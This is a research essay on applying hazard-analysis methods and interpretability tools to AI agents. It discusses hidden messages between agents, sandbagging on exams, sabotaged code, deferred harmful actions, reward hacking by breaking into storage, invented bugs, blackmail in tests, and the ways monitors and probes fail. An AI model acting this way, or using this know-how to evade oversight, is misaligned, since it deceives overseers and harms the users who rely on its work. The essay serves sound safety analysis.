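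Removing the impossible tasks would have taken away much of the agents' reason to cheat. The agents' instructions also matter. OpenAI found that the scaffold and system prompt of its public products could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. Lemieux and Abouzeid interpret the whole record as showing that an agent looks for another route when the permitted one is blocked, and that the available means and surrounding controls determine whether this does harm.

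At AISI, the agent's written instructions did not ban inventing people, so a monitor that compared the agent's actions with those instructions would have needed a new rule to catch this.

### Incidents that nobody would find

We would expect a record of visible deviations even if many hazards left none, because people rarely discover hazards that leave no deviation. Lemieux and Abouzeid acknowledge that their 18 incidents include only those that somebody observed and an organisation disclosed.

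Let $\nu$ be the share of all incidents that leave no visible deviation. Suppose people discover such an incident with probability $d_h$ and a visible one with probability $d_v$. The share of hidden incidents in the record is then

$$\frac{\nu d_h}{\nu d_h + (1-\nu) d_v}.$$

Suppose people discover 80% of visible incidents but only 2% of hidden ones. If half of all incidents are hidden, they make up about 2.4% of the record, and a record of 18 independent incidents has a 64% chance of containing none. If only a tenth are hidden, that chance is 95%. A record with no hidden incidents is only about 1.5 times as likely in the second case, so it is only weak evidence of how common hidden incidents are.

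OpenAI's investigation shows that misconduct can go undetected until someone has a reason to look for it, although this doesn't show that hidden incidents are common. After the attack, OpenAI used new methods to search millions of old runs. In one run, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It broke into where the library was stored, copied the code and submitted it. The submission was wrong only in how the agent got it. It matched the reference exactly, so the automatic grader rewarded it, which made similar behaviour more likely in future.

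*Cadence* (2026) counts the failures a monitor missed, though these were honest mistakes rather than sabotage. The monitor checked a coding agent's actions against fixed rules as it attempted 300 tasks. The agent failed 152 of them, and in 35 of those the monitor never intervened. For example, the agent had edited the wrong part of the code or fixed only part of the problem. The researchers could count these misses because the benchmark identified failed tasks independently of the monitor, but nobody has a similar way to identify sabotage in real use.

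Investigators can reduce the selection effect by examining runs that raised no alarm. AISI did this when it reviewed all 122 runs, and it is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed. Wijk and colleagues had a narrower sample because OpenAI chose most of their transcripts by searching for the "zz" that marked messages on the board. That search would have missed an agent that communicated only in some other way. A random sample would avoid this problem, but reviewers would still have to recognise a hazard in a transcript that looks normal.

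## Would a HAZOP or another hazard-analysis method name these hazards?

A reviewer is more likely to recognise a hazard in a normal-looking transcript if someone described it beforehand. The invoicing company's HAZOP team could list hidden messages, sandbagging, sabotaged code and deferred actions on its worksheet before the agent starts work. Whether the guidewords lead the team to these hazards depends mostly on how the team words the design intent.

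### Two ways to state the intent

The company might specify that messages to the reviewing agent be "at most 100 words of readable English, with no passwords or customer data". A script can test most of this. It could instead specify that each message "tells the reviewer what changed and why, and conveys nothing else". The table applies the same guidewords to both kinds of statement, at the interface each hazard would pass through.

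| Hazard | Guideword and property | Deviation if the intent covers format and permissions | Deviation if the intent covers content and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden message | AS WELL AS, message | The message contains a password | The wording tells the reader something besides the change |
| Sandbagging | LESS, security review | The agent reads fewer files than the ticket lists | The agent reports fewer flaws than it could find |
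| Sabotaged code | OTHER THAN, edit | The agent edits a file that is not on the list | The code does something other than what the company wants |
| Deferred action | LATE or AFTER, scheduled job | The job runs outside its permitted hours | A harmless-looking change does harm after the ticket is closed |

The guidewords can identify all four hazards when applied to the broader intent, but none when applied to the narrower one. The deviations in the third column are also worth checking for.

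A hazard can fit more than one guideword. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, says OTHER THAN means that no part of the intention is achieved and something quite different happens. The faulty discount code gives the right discount on most invoices, so AS WELL AS arguably fits it better. The choice of guideword matters little, because BSI expects teams to reach the same deviation from different combinations and tells them to add cross-references. The overlap also gives a team several chances to think of the same hazard.

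A team that copied the standard's interpretations of the guide words for programmable systems would do worse. It would record only a slow report for LESS and a late job for LATE.

According to BSI, most documented intents cover only basic functions under normal conditions and rarely mention undesirable activities, though the team should still consider them. Verifying the intent is outside the scope of a HAZOP. The study leader only has to make sure the intent is correct and complete enough for the study to go ahead, so anything it leaves out may be missing from every row of the worksheet.

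The last column is also easy to fill in for someone who already knows the four hazards. A team that had never heard of steganography might apply AS WELL AS to the broader intent and think only of a chatty message that wastes the reviewer's time. Or it might think of a hidden message and drop the row, because a HAZOP pursues only deviations that the team finds credible. Dropping it would have been reasonable before researchers had seen agents invent private codes.

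A checklist can make up for some of this. Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017) explains that the 2016 edition of the standard suggests ending with a "common sense check" based on a checklist. The standard also lets teams apply guidewords to matters that are not strictly properties of a node, such as access and maintenance. For an agent, these could include its effort and the later use of whatever it leaves behind. The company could put the four hazards on the checklist, but then the team would be relying on earlier research to identify them rather than on the guidewords.

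### A worksheet row without a check

Rewording the intent doesn't give the company anything new to measure. A script still can't test whether a message "conveys nothing else", so a hidden message will still pass.

The team would therefore have to leave the safeguard column empty in these rows or fill it with a restriction, such as a single approved phrase for every message. The rows are still useful because the team assigns each unresolved action to a named person, and the company can't later claim that it has a check for every hazard it knows about. The company also knows where more tests of the same kind would waste money.

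### HAZOP's record in chemical plants

Chemical engineers have used HAZOPs for half a century and have found that they can miss hazards. In *HAZOP: Our Primary Guide in the Land of Process Risks*, Pasman and Rogers of Texas A&M University call HAZOP the most important tool for identifying process risks. But they also call identifying accident scenarios an "Achilles heel" of risk assessment, and note that many accidents followed scenarios nobody had thought of during the analysis.

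Several studies have checked, after an incident, whether the earlier hazard analysis had predicted it. They commonly found that it had identified only about half of the important scenarios. This probably makes hazard analysis look worse than it is, because companies put safeguards around the scenarios they identify. Suppose a team identifies a share $c$ of all scenarios, each equally likely to arise, and its safeguards prevent a share $e$ of the resulting incidents. The share of actual incidents that the team had foreseen is then

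$$\frac{c(1-e)}{c(1-e) + (1-c)}.$$

If a team identifies 91% of the scenarios and its safeguards prevent 90% of the incidents it foresees, it will have foreseen only about half of the incidents that happen.

Following a plant from the beginning would be better. Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, examined how complete a risk analysis was during the construction and operation of a chemical plant. He also set a useful standard, that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated. The invoicing company could meet this standard for hidden messages by recording that it has identified the hazard but cannot detect the messages.

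Hazard-analysis teams miss some scenarios for human reasons. *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, 2017) lists significant challenges for HAZOP, starting with the quality of the team's imagination. Primatech's *Completeness of Scenario Identification in PHA* (2018) adds poor quality control and the team's subjective judgement of what is credible. Pasman and Rogers mention that people who brainstorm all morning tire and get much less done in the afternoon.

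Other reasons lie in the method. Primatech's *Addressing Weaknesses in HAZOP Studies* lists the main points of Paul Baybutt's 2015 critique of HAZOP, including the limitations of guidewords, the difficulty of identifying every relevant aspect of the design intent, and the treatment of several deviations at once. Baybutt also warns that the orderly structure of a HAZOP gives a "deceptive sense of security". This warning applies to the invoicing team, which could fill in every combination of guideword and property for an intent that omits purpose and produce a worksheet that looks as thorough as one that includes it.

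Attempts to automate HAZOP have had mixed results. Pasman and Rogers report that experts judged only 10–30% of the scenarios from one system, HAZID, to be correct and useful, though other developers claim much better results.

Plant operators can learn about missed scenarios from near misses and minor upsets, as Pasman and Rogers recommend. For example, a pump that nearly overheats leaves a temperature record. The invoicing company lacks this advantage, because an agent that nearly leaks a secret through its choice of words may leave nothing that anyone would recognise as a near miss.

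### Combining HAZOP with other methods

BSI advises against relying entirely on HAZOP for a complex system. It acknowledges that HAZOP examines parts individually, while a serious hazard sometimes involves several parts, and that teams often fail to follow a deviation's effects from one part to the next. It recommends also using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts from the possible failures of one critical component, and fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an unwanted event through the combinations of causes that could produce it.

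A fault tree would suit the lost invoice archive well. Let $S$ be the script that deletes old files from the scratch folder, $M$ the archive's move into that folder, and $J$ the nightly job that runs the script. The loss $L$ requires all three:

$$L = S \wedge M \wedge J.$$

An analyst who starts from "the company loses its archive" has a reason to look for everything that can delete or move files, while a reviewer who sees only a single ticket does not.

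Analysts also use fault trees to estimate probabilities, which is riskier here. If an honest agent had a 1% chance of making each change, independently of the others, the chance of all three would be

$$0.01^3 = \text{one in a million}.$$

An agent that wanted to destroy the archive would make all three changes on purpose. The chance of losing the archive would then be close to the chance that the agent has this aim, and the company has no estimate of how likely that aim is.

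Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that has led thousands of HAZOPs, defends the method more strongly. It expects a team to find most scenarios, and nearly all the major ones, if the team has a competent leader, expert members and up-to-date drawings, and studies startup, shutdown and maintenance separately. It attributes most of the misses in its own HAZOPs to clients who refused to consider one of these modes. A company that sells HAZOPs has an interest in this explanation, but the advice about operating modes is sensible.

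An agent has operating modes too. A HAZOP team mostly considers what is on its diagram, and a diagram of how the invoicing agent handles a ticket would leave out the exam in which the agent might hold back. The company should therefore add separate nodes for the exam, model upgrades, and jobs that run while the model is idle. BSI also recommends periodic reviews to catch "creeping change", which describes how three tickets in a month led to the loss of the archive.

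### STPA applied to a sandbagged exam

Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that HAZOP, fault trees and similar tools rest on incomplete assumptions about what causes accidents now, especially in systems that depend heavily on computers. Her alternative, STPA, treats safety as a control problem. A controller is anyone or anything that gives commands, such as a manager, a program or an agent. An accident can happen because a controller gives the wrong command at the wrong moment, even if every component works as designed.

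STPA has four steps. The agent found 60 of 100 planted flaws in the exam. Suppose the invoicing company's security lead uses that result to decide whether the agent may merge small changes without review.

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The loss is that customers pay wrong amounts. The hazard is that the safeguards are too weak for what the agent can do. Turning the hazard around gives a constraint: the safeguards must match the agent's actual ability.
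2. **Model the control structure.** The security lead controls the agent by granting permissions, and the agent controls the code by editing it. Feedback flows the other way. The lead receives exam scores and logs, and the agent receives test results. Each controller has a process model, which is its picture of the thing it controls, and a control algorithm, which is how it decides what to do.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** For every command, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if the controller doesn't give it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it in force for the wrong length of time. One unsafe action here is that the lead lets the agent merge without review although it can plant faults that the tests would miss. Another is that the permission stays in force after a model upgrade.
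4. **Find loss scenarios.** The analyst works around the control loop and asks how each unsafe action, or the hazard itself, could come about.

The last step has its own set of questions, which Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, take from the engineer John Thomas. Applied to the invoicing company, they could give these answers:

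| Where the control loop goes wrong | Possible scenario |
|---|---|
| The feedback is correct, but the controller decides badly | The lead knows that the agent is highly skilled, but trusts it after a thousand tickets without trouble |
| The feedback is wrong, late or missing | The agent could have found 90 flaws but reported 60 |
| The controller gives the right command, but it isn't carried out | The lead withdraws the permission, but the agent still has a password that works |
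| The command arrives, but the controlled process doesn't respond as expected | The agent loses its access, but a job that it scheduled earlier keeps running |

The second row describes sandbagging. The analyst can find it by asking what would happen if the score were wrong, even without having heard of models that deliberately underperform. The last row could describe a deferred action. For these two hazards, STPA seems more likely than a HAZOP of the agent's interfaces to prompt the right question, because STPA requires the analyst to consider who relies on each piece of information and for what decision.

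STPA also covers the people around the agent. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff traced an alarm to its agents' message board and advised that the run did not need to stop. In STPA terms, a controller failed to give a needed command. A HAZOP of the agents' tool calls has no obvious category for this mistake, because it was not in anything the agents sent.

But the analysis gives no estimate of how likely the score is to be wrong. The lead still has only the number 60, with no way to tell from the analysis whether it is wrong.

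### Two published analyses

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analyzes a scenario in which an AI company uses an agent for internal research without knowing whether it can trust the agent. Other models and a human auditor check the work, and the scaffold resets the agent's memory between tasks. The analysis focuses on theft of confidential code.

Two of the report's four hazards appear in his results, but they have different origins. His list of 18 hazards includes hidden messages, which he describes as sensitive data embedded in outputs that seem benign. He took this list from a threat model that he assumed someone had already developed, so the list didn't come from STPA.

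The other case came from the analysis itself. When Mylius went through the agent's requests for access to local files, he found that the agent could use the files to carry information past its memory resets. In his loss scenario, the agent makes small changes to files that it has permission to edit, and uses them to plan an attack over several sessions. He traces this to three weaknesses:

- the automated review doesn't look for patterns of small, frequent edits,
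- the list of permitted file operations is too generous, and
- the designers assumed that the agent would use files only for its tasks.

This is a deferred action, and each weakness suggests something the company could change. Agents at OpenAI and AISI later left each other notes, code and instructions in a similar way, though mostly openly.

Mylius compares STPA mainly with unstructured workshops and does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes. No second team analysed the same scenario with HAZOP. As evidence that STPA saves trouble in practice, he cites a separate pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Those incidents concerned the reliability of Google's services, not misbehaving models.

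Carlucci and colleagues studied a coding agent at an imaginary AI company, which they based on real companies' public documents. They considered HAZOP but set it aside because it assumes well-defined nodes with a clear design intent, and no adversary. The objection about nodes is too strong, since a coding agent's tool calls make reasonably good nodes and the company can write an intent for each. The objection about adversaries is more convincing. Carlucci and colleagues note that internal coding agents can inspect the documentation and code of their own safeguards, whereas a corroded pipe doesn't adapt to the safeguards around it.

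They used two other methods alongside STPA. The first, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), is a way to find gaps in a description of how an organisation intends to control something. They applied it to published safety frameworks, system cards and laws, and found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. For example, the documents named someone who may expand the use of a model before a full audit, but nobody with the matching authority to restrict it. The companies may well have such a person, but an outsider can't confirm this. This sort of gap matters after an alarm like OpenAI's, when somebody has to decide whether to stop a run.

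The second, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), examines how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to an accident when nothing has failed. Carlucci and colleagues describe four ways in which this could happen:

1. Permission exceptions accumulate and staff loosen the alarms, all for the same reasons, so several safeguards weaken together.
2. A model upgrade changes the agent's behaviour overnight, while the monitors are still tuned to the old model.
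3. The agent's code and tests gradually become the standard by which people judge its later work.
4. Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and confirm what it says instead of examining the code independently.

The fourth pattern would help sabotaged code get through review. It also fits the experiment in which most developers missed an agent's sabotage, partly because its cover story seemed plausible. The invoicing company could have reviewers read the code before the explanation.

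The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is limited in dealing with hidden hazards because it assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions. The researchers acknowledge this limit, which puts an agent that deliberately evades its safeguards outside the method. The researchers also had to drop FRAM's usual assumption that technology behaves predictably.

None of the three analyses used a company's internal records, so they show what could go wrong but not how often it does. For the STPA, the researchers had a language model produce about 250 loss scenarios and another instance group them into roughly 30 types. One type is output that is safe in isolation but creates a vulnerability when combined with the existing state of the system. This describes the lost archive almost exactly, yet their table oddly links this type only to the case in which the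 agent fails to write code it was asked for. A company that used models to speed up its own analysis would need someone to check such links.

### From hazards to rules for tool calls

A hazard analysis is most useful when it produces a rule that software can enforce. Doshi and colleagues used STPA to find that a calendar agent could reveal a medical appointment, and they propose four kinds of rule. The last column of the table adds possible rules for the invoicing agent.

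| Kind of rule | Calendar agent | Invoicing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Block | No private data in emails to people who shouldn't see it | No edits to a note that a scheduled job reads |
| Require | After changing an event, email each attendee once | Before scheduling a job that deletes files, list what it will delete in its first month |
| Allow without asking | The first such email to each attendee | Edits to the matching test file |
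| Ask a person | Including private details in an email | Scheduling any job that deletes files |

The second and fourth rules together would probably have saved the archive. On 1 April, the engineer would have seen a list of thousands of invoices due for deletion on 16 April. The rules work without anyone knowing whether the agent planned the loss. The scaffold can enforce them because they concern only which tools the agent calls and in what order.

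Hidden messages are harder. Doshi and colleagues require that information derived from private data stay at least as private as the original. Once the invoicing agent has read that the company plans to drop its contractor, anything it writes might depend on that fact, so a strict rule would block every later message to the contractor. A looser rule would require identifying which words depend on the secret, which the company couldn't do in the first place. Doshi and colleagues also suggest removing unrelated private data from the agent's context before it writes the message. This is better because the message then can't reveal that data.

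Rules of this kind don't help with sandbagging or code sabotage, because both can involve the same tools, files and order of steps as honest work.

Doshi and colleagues limit their approach to agents with a narrow task, because it is hard to write precise requirements for an agent that may do anything. Their rules need labels, so they want the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, to require labels showing what each tool can do, how confidential its data are and how far to trust its output. A company can label its own tools, but it has less reason to believe the labels on a stranger's tools.

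### A controller without a design document

In STPA, every controller has a process model and a control algorithm, so the method can represent flaws inside the agent. A thermostat's process model might be "the room is at 17 degrees" and its algorithm "heat if the room is below 20". An analyst can read the thermostat's program to find out why it overheated a room. The analyst can also read the scaffold's source code, and can read the security lead's written procedures and interview the lead.

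An analyst can draw a box for a language model's control algorithm but has no specification to put in it. The model's instructions state what the company asked for, but its decisions also depend on its weights, which nobody wrote by hand.

The published analyses mostly do not fill this gap. Mylius applies STPA to the system around the model and treats the model's inner workings as a separate field of research. Carlucci and colleagues list code with backdoors among the agent's unsafe control actions. The only general cause they link to it is over-trust, where a controller stops scrutinising output because past results were good. Over-trust may explain why a reviewer lets a backdoor through, but it does not explain why an agent would write one.

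An analyst can fill the box with guesses based on behaviour. Carlucci and colleagues, for example, suggest that an agent may have learned to put finishing a task ahead of obeying a stop signal. That guess has some support, because researchers have seen agents remove file protections to finish an edit. Behaviour is much less useful for analysing a sleeper model that has not yet encountered its trigger, or an agent that holds back in every test. In those cases, the analyst would need to examine the computations that produce the behaviour.

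## What can evidence from inside the model add?

If a safe model and an unsafe one produce the same outputs from the same inputs, only the internal causes of those outputs can differ. These causes do no harm by themselves, but they may indicate what the model will do in untested situations.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) asked two versions of one language model whether they had a particular hidden goal, and both denied it. One version had learned in training to pursue and conceal that goal, so its denial was a lie, while the other version's denial was true. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure. A classifier that read the models' internal activity still scored a lie above an honest denial 99.5% of the time.

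### Reasoning that the model writes down

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. The scaffold can log this text like any other output, so a monitor can read it without special tools.

A model's written reasoning is most informative when the model can't solve the problem without it. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next word, so if a problem takes more steps than that, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. When it can solve the problem without writing, the text may omit the real reason for the answer or give a different one. The NEST experiments fit this account, since the models tested could rarely solve a hard problem while writing about something else.

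In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests. Astra does a task, and a monitor then answers a question about it, such as whether a hint changed Astra's answer. The monitor sees Astra's reasoning, its actions or both. Its score is

$$\text{share of real cases caught} \times \text{share of innocent cases cleared},$$

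so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

Monitors that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Astra tended to write less and often left out evidence the monitors needed. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, but not in every case. In one set of health questions, information the testers had added shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

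Astra can also do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could. AISI's tests suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. This is probably the most worrying result for monitoring, because a monitor can't read reasoning that the model doesn't need to write.

Astra also has more control over what it writes. OpenAI gave models problems with an instruction about the style of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. OpenAI is still investigating the cause, but is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training.

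More encouragingly, the same document reports no sign that Astra can conceal necessary reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. Most of the evasion OpenAI saw came from tests in which Astra was told to evade. A monitor designed for one sabotage test caught almost all sabotage when it could read both reasoning and actions.

OpenAI also simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, which OpenAI takes as a sign that Astra is better aligned. That may be true, but the monitor would also raise fewer flags for a model that was harder to monitor, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

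OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond some limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned. It is investigating activation monitoring as one alternative.

### How a probe works

Activations are the numbers that a model computes at each layer for each token of text. A linear probe turns them into a single score:

1. Collect examples of honest and deceptive text. Run the model on each one and save the activations $h$ at a chosen layer and token.
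2. Find weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that bring the score
$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$
close to 1 for the deceptive examples and close to 0 for the honest ones.
3. Score some new honest examples, and set a threshold that only a small share of them exceed, such as 1%.
4. In use, flag whatever scores above the threshold.

Researchers usually report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random deceptive example scores higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms. With a 1% false-alarm rate per step, an honest agent that takes 100 steps will set off one alarm on average.

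Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 152,980 conversations, about half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to believe was false, such as one that contradicted an earlier tool result. Most of the conversations end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by a true or false reply. Their best probes were more complex than linear probes and read several layers and many tokens at once.

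The researchers tested the probes on agents that had an ordinary job and a secret instruction to also do something harmful. After every tool call, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared each probe's scores for the replies "No" and "Yes". On two sets of tasks, the best probes had AUROCs of 98.7% and 98.0%. The best monitors that read only the agents' actions had AUROCs of 97.7% and 97.6%, and cost far more to run.

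The difference was larger at a strict threshold. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe on one large model caught more of the steps taken after the harmful task began than a strong text monitor did, by 25 to 28 percentage points. The researchers set each threshold on the test data, though, so a company that sets one in advance may get a different rate.

The probes may also have had an advantage over the text monitors, because the secret instruction influenced the agent's activations but wasn't visible to the monitors. The researchers partly allowed for this by counting steps as innocent until the sabotage started, although the instruction was already in the agent's context. An agent that decided on sabotage by itself would be a more demanding test.

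### Why a probe may fail on a different kind of lie

Probes trained on staged deception can detect other staged deception very well. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who trained probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or to deceive and got AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception that was not in the training data. But it also cites a study by Taufeeque and colleagues of four models after reinforcement learning, in which the probes' average AUROC fell to 0.376 outside their training domain, although the reinforcement learning had not targeted the probes. An AUROC below 0.5 means that a probe tends to rank honest examples as more deceptive than lies.

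A simple model shows how a probe can end up backwards. Let $t$ be 1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false, and let $r$ be 1 if the model calls it true and −1 if the model calls it false. Suppose a probe for truth has learned the score

$$s = \alpha t + (1 - \alpha) r, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

When the model is honest, $r = t$, so $s = t$ whatever $\alpha$ is. Honest examples therefore can't show whether the probe tracks the truth or just the model's answer. When the model lies, $r = -t$ and $s = (2\alpha - 1)t$, so the probe is wrong about every statement if $\alpha$ is less than one half.

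In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes trained only on contexts where the model complied had AUROCs near zero when it lied. Probes trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts reached 1.000 at the final layer. The information was in the activations, but the first set of training examples did not isolate it. Training on staged lies carries a similar risk. If every lie in the training data follows an instruction to lie, the probe may learn to detect the instruction rather than the lie.

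Deception may also have no single pattern inside a model. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, removed the direction it found from the model's activations, and repeated the process with new probes. They found 20 separate directions in one small model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. A probe that has learned only a few of these could miss a lie that appears along the others.

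Hollinsworth and colleagues responded with more varied data, and their probes were still improving when the data ran out. They also tested the probes on lies that no researcher had staged. Models developed in China sometimes give false answers to politically sensitive questions, and the probes separated clearly deceptive answers from clearly truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 98% on all but the smallest model.

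Probe AUROC was above 90% on five of eight models with hidden goals. *Did you lie?* had found probes ineffective in this setting, so this is progress. However, a much simpler method did equally well. The researchers asked the model whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. The median AUROC was 91.3% for this method and 90.8% for their most elaborate probe.

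### Searching for a planted behaviour

A probe tests for something that someone has already thought of. An alignment audit searches more broadly for hidden or unintended behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models to measure how well such audits work.

Researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, secret political loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. They planted each one in two ways, training some models on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and others on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either of two methods, which gives $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models.

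An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the tool does | Does it use the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion | The model continues raw text, outside the chat format | No | 58.0% |
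| User sampling | The model writes the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | The model continues an answer that the auditor has begun | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | The agent reads about earlier test conversations | No | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The auditor shifts the activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

For the three best tools, a helper model wrote many different prompts. Without that help, the same tools did no better than chat.

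Five tools that look inside the model raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by three or four percentage points.

Some tools produced misleading evidence. Honesty steering made models claim faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. In other cases the agent failed to use good evidence. One model had learned to hard-code expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into components that people can label, found components about programming contests, but the agent still asked generic coding questions. On a model that opposed AI regulation, the same tool raised successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, but prefilling achieved 15 in 16 without examining the model's internals.

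These figures come from one rather small investigator using the tool, and a stronger investigator might make better use of the internal evidence. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that develop during ordinary training, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out.

An audit that finds nothing is only limited evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has one. If the audit would find such a behaviour 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing reduces the chance to about 4.5%. With a success rate of 22.2%, the average for the hardest type of model in the benchmark, the chance would fall only to about 8%. The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent always makes ten guesses.

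### Could internal features be HAZOP nodes?

The invoicing company's tool-call graph shows the model as a single box. If researchers could divide that box into parts, a HAZOP team might examine each part as a node.

The engineer who drew the line from tank A to the reactor can say what it is for, but researchers can look for a model's features only after training. Features are patterns in the model's activations that correspond to something people can name.

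Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, have developed one of the more advanced ways to find them. Their method, the Jacobian lens, looks for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer $\ell$ they calculate

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right],$$

the average effect that a small change in the activations at position $t$ has on the final layer at the same or a later position $t'$. They average over a thousand texts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's own last step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The top tokens are the ones that the activation generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later.

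The features found this way affect what the model does. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" appeared in the lens before the model answered. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "Rugby", the model's answer was rugby.

When researchers suppressed the strongest features of this kind, the model could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, but it lost most of its ability to reason in several steps. Its performance on maths problems fell much less if it could write out its working, which supports the view that written reasoning often helps the model reach its answer.

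The lens can also reveal intentions that don't appear in the output. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to invent one. The lens showed the word "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" as it settled on adding the bug, before any such word appeared in the model's own text.

If the HAZOP team makes the feature for "fake" a node, it has to write a design intent for it. "Stays inactive" would be wrong, because the feature can accompany the detection of deception as well as deception itself. When Claude Opus 4.5 read some forged search results, for example, "fake" and "injection" appeared in the lens because the model had correctly recognised an attempt to manipulate it.

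The team could write a narrower intent, for instance that no feature for concealment is active while the agent writes an edit. Applying the guideword AS WELL AS would then give a useful deviation, such as "secretly" appearing during work on the discount code. But the team would be inventing this intent after training, and would have to test how often the feature is active in honest work, for example when a ticket is about hiding customers' passwords.

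Features are also a poor basis for claiming that a HAZOP is complete, because a HAZOP covers only what is on the drawing, and the features leave out most of what happens in the model. About 25 of the lens's word patterns are active at a time, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. The basic lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and it is mostly unreadable in the first third of the model. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all misaligned reasoning passes through these features, and suggest that a well-practised bad habit might not.

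Features are therefore more like instruments than nodes. A team can keep the whole model as one node and use the lens to monitor it. The lens may give a useful warning, but the absence of a warning doesn't rule out hazards in the parts it can't measure.

### Which hazards the evidence reaches

Internal evidence is strongest for sabotaged code, because the model has to write the fault at a particular moment and a probe can take a reading then. An agent that planted a fault and an honest one that forgot about split payments could make identical edits, so a reviewer couldn't tell their intent from the code. A probe for deception might go off for the first agent but should not for the second.

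Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had become more broadly misaligned. They gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, including one for a program that checks credit-card numbers. As the model began its answer to that request, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", while for a clean version of the model it showed "code" and "request". Later safety training weakened the signal but did not remove it. The company wouldn't have a clean version for comparison, and neither method shows where the fault in the code is. The company could still use an alarm to decide which edits to send for slow, expert review.

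The evidence for hidden messages is weaker and more indirect. A probe that finds the secret in the sender's activations proves little, because an honest sender knows it too. The auditor has to show that the secret influenced the choice of words. Written reasoning may help if the code takes some planning. In one OpenAI test where agents had to smuggle out confidential figures, GPT-5.6 Sol used acrostics and image data, which were harder to spot from its actions than the encoded comments Astra usually left. The invoicing company also can't look inside its contractor's model.

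Probes have mixed success at detecting sandbagging, as the blue team found in the sandbagging game. Of the eight models with hidden goals, Hollinsworth and colleagues had their worst result on one trained to underperform at maths, with an AUROC of 63%. They argue that the model may not have believed it had this goal when they asked. The AUROC rose to 93% once the model's context included an example of the behaviour. This suggests that an auditor should ask a model about an exam it has just taken rather than about its goals in general. Reading a model's reasoning is less promising, since Astra could underperform on request without alerting even monitors designed to detect sandbagging.

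The Jacobian lens might help with models that behave well only because they recognise a test. In a scenario that tempts a model to commit blackmail, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed features such as "fake" and "fictional" in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then wrote that it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The invoicing company could try something similar in its exam and see whether the score changes. It would also need to run the procedure on a model known to be honest, because tampering with activations can change a score for other reasons.

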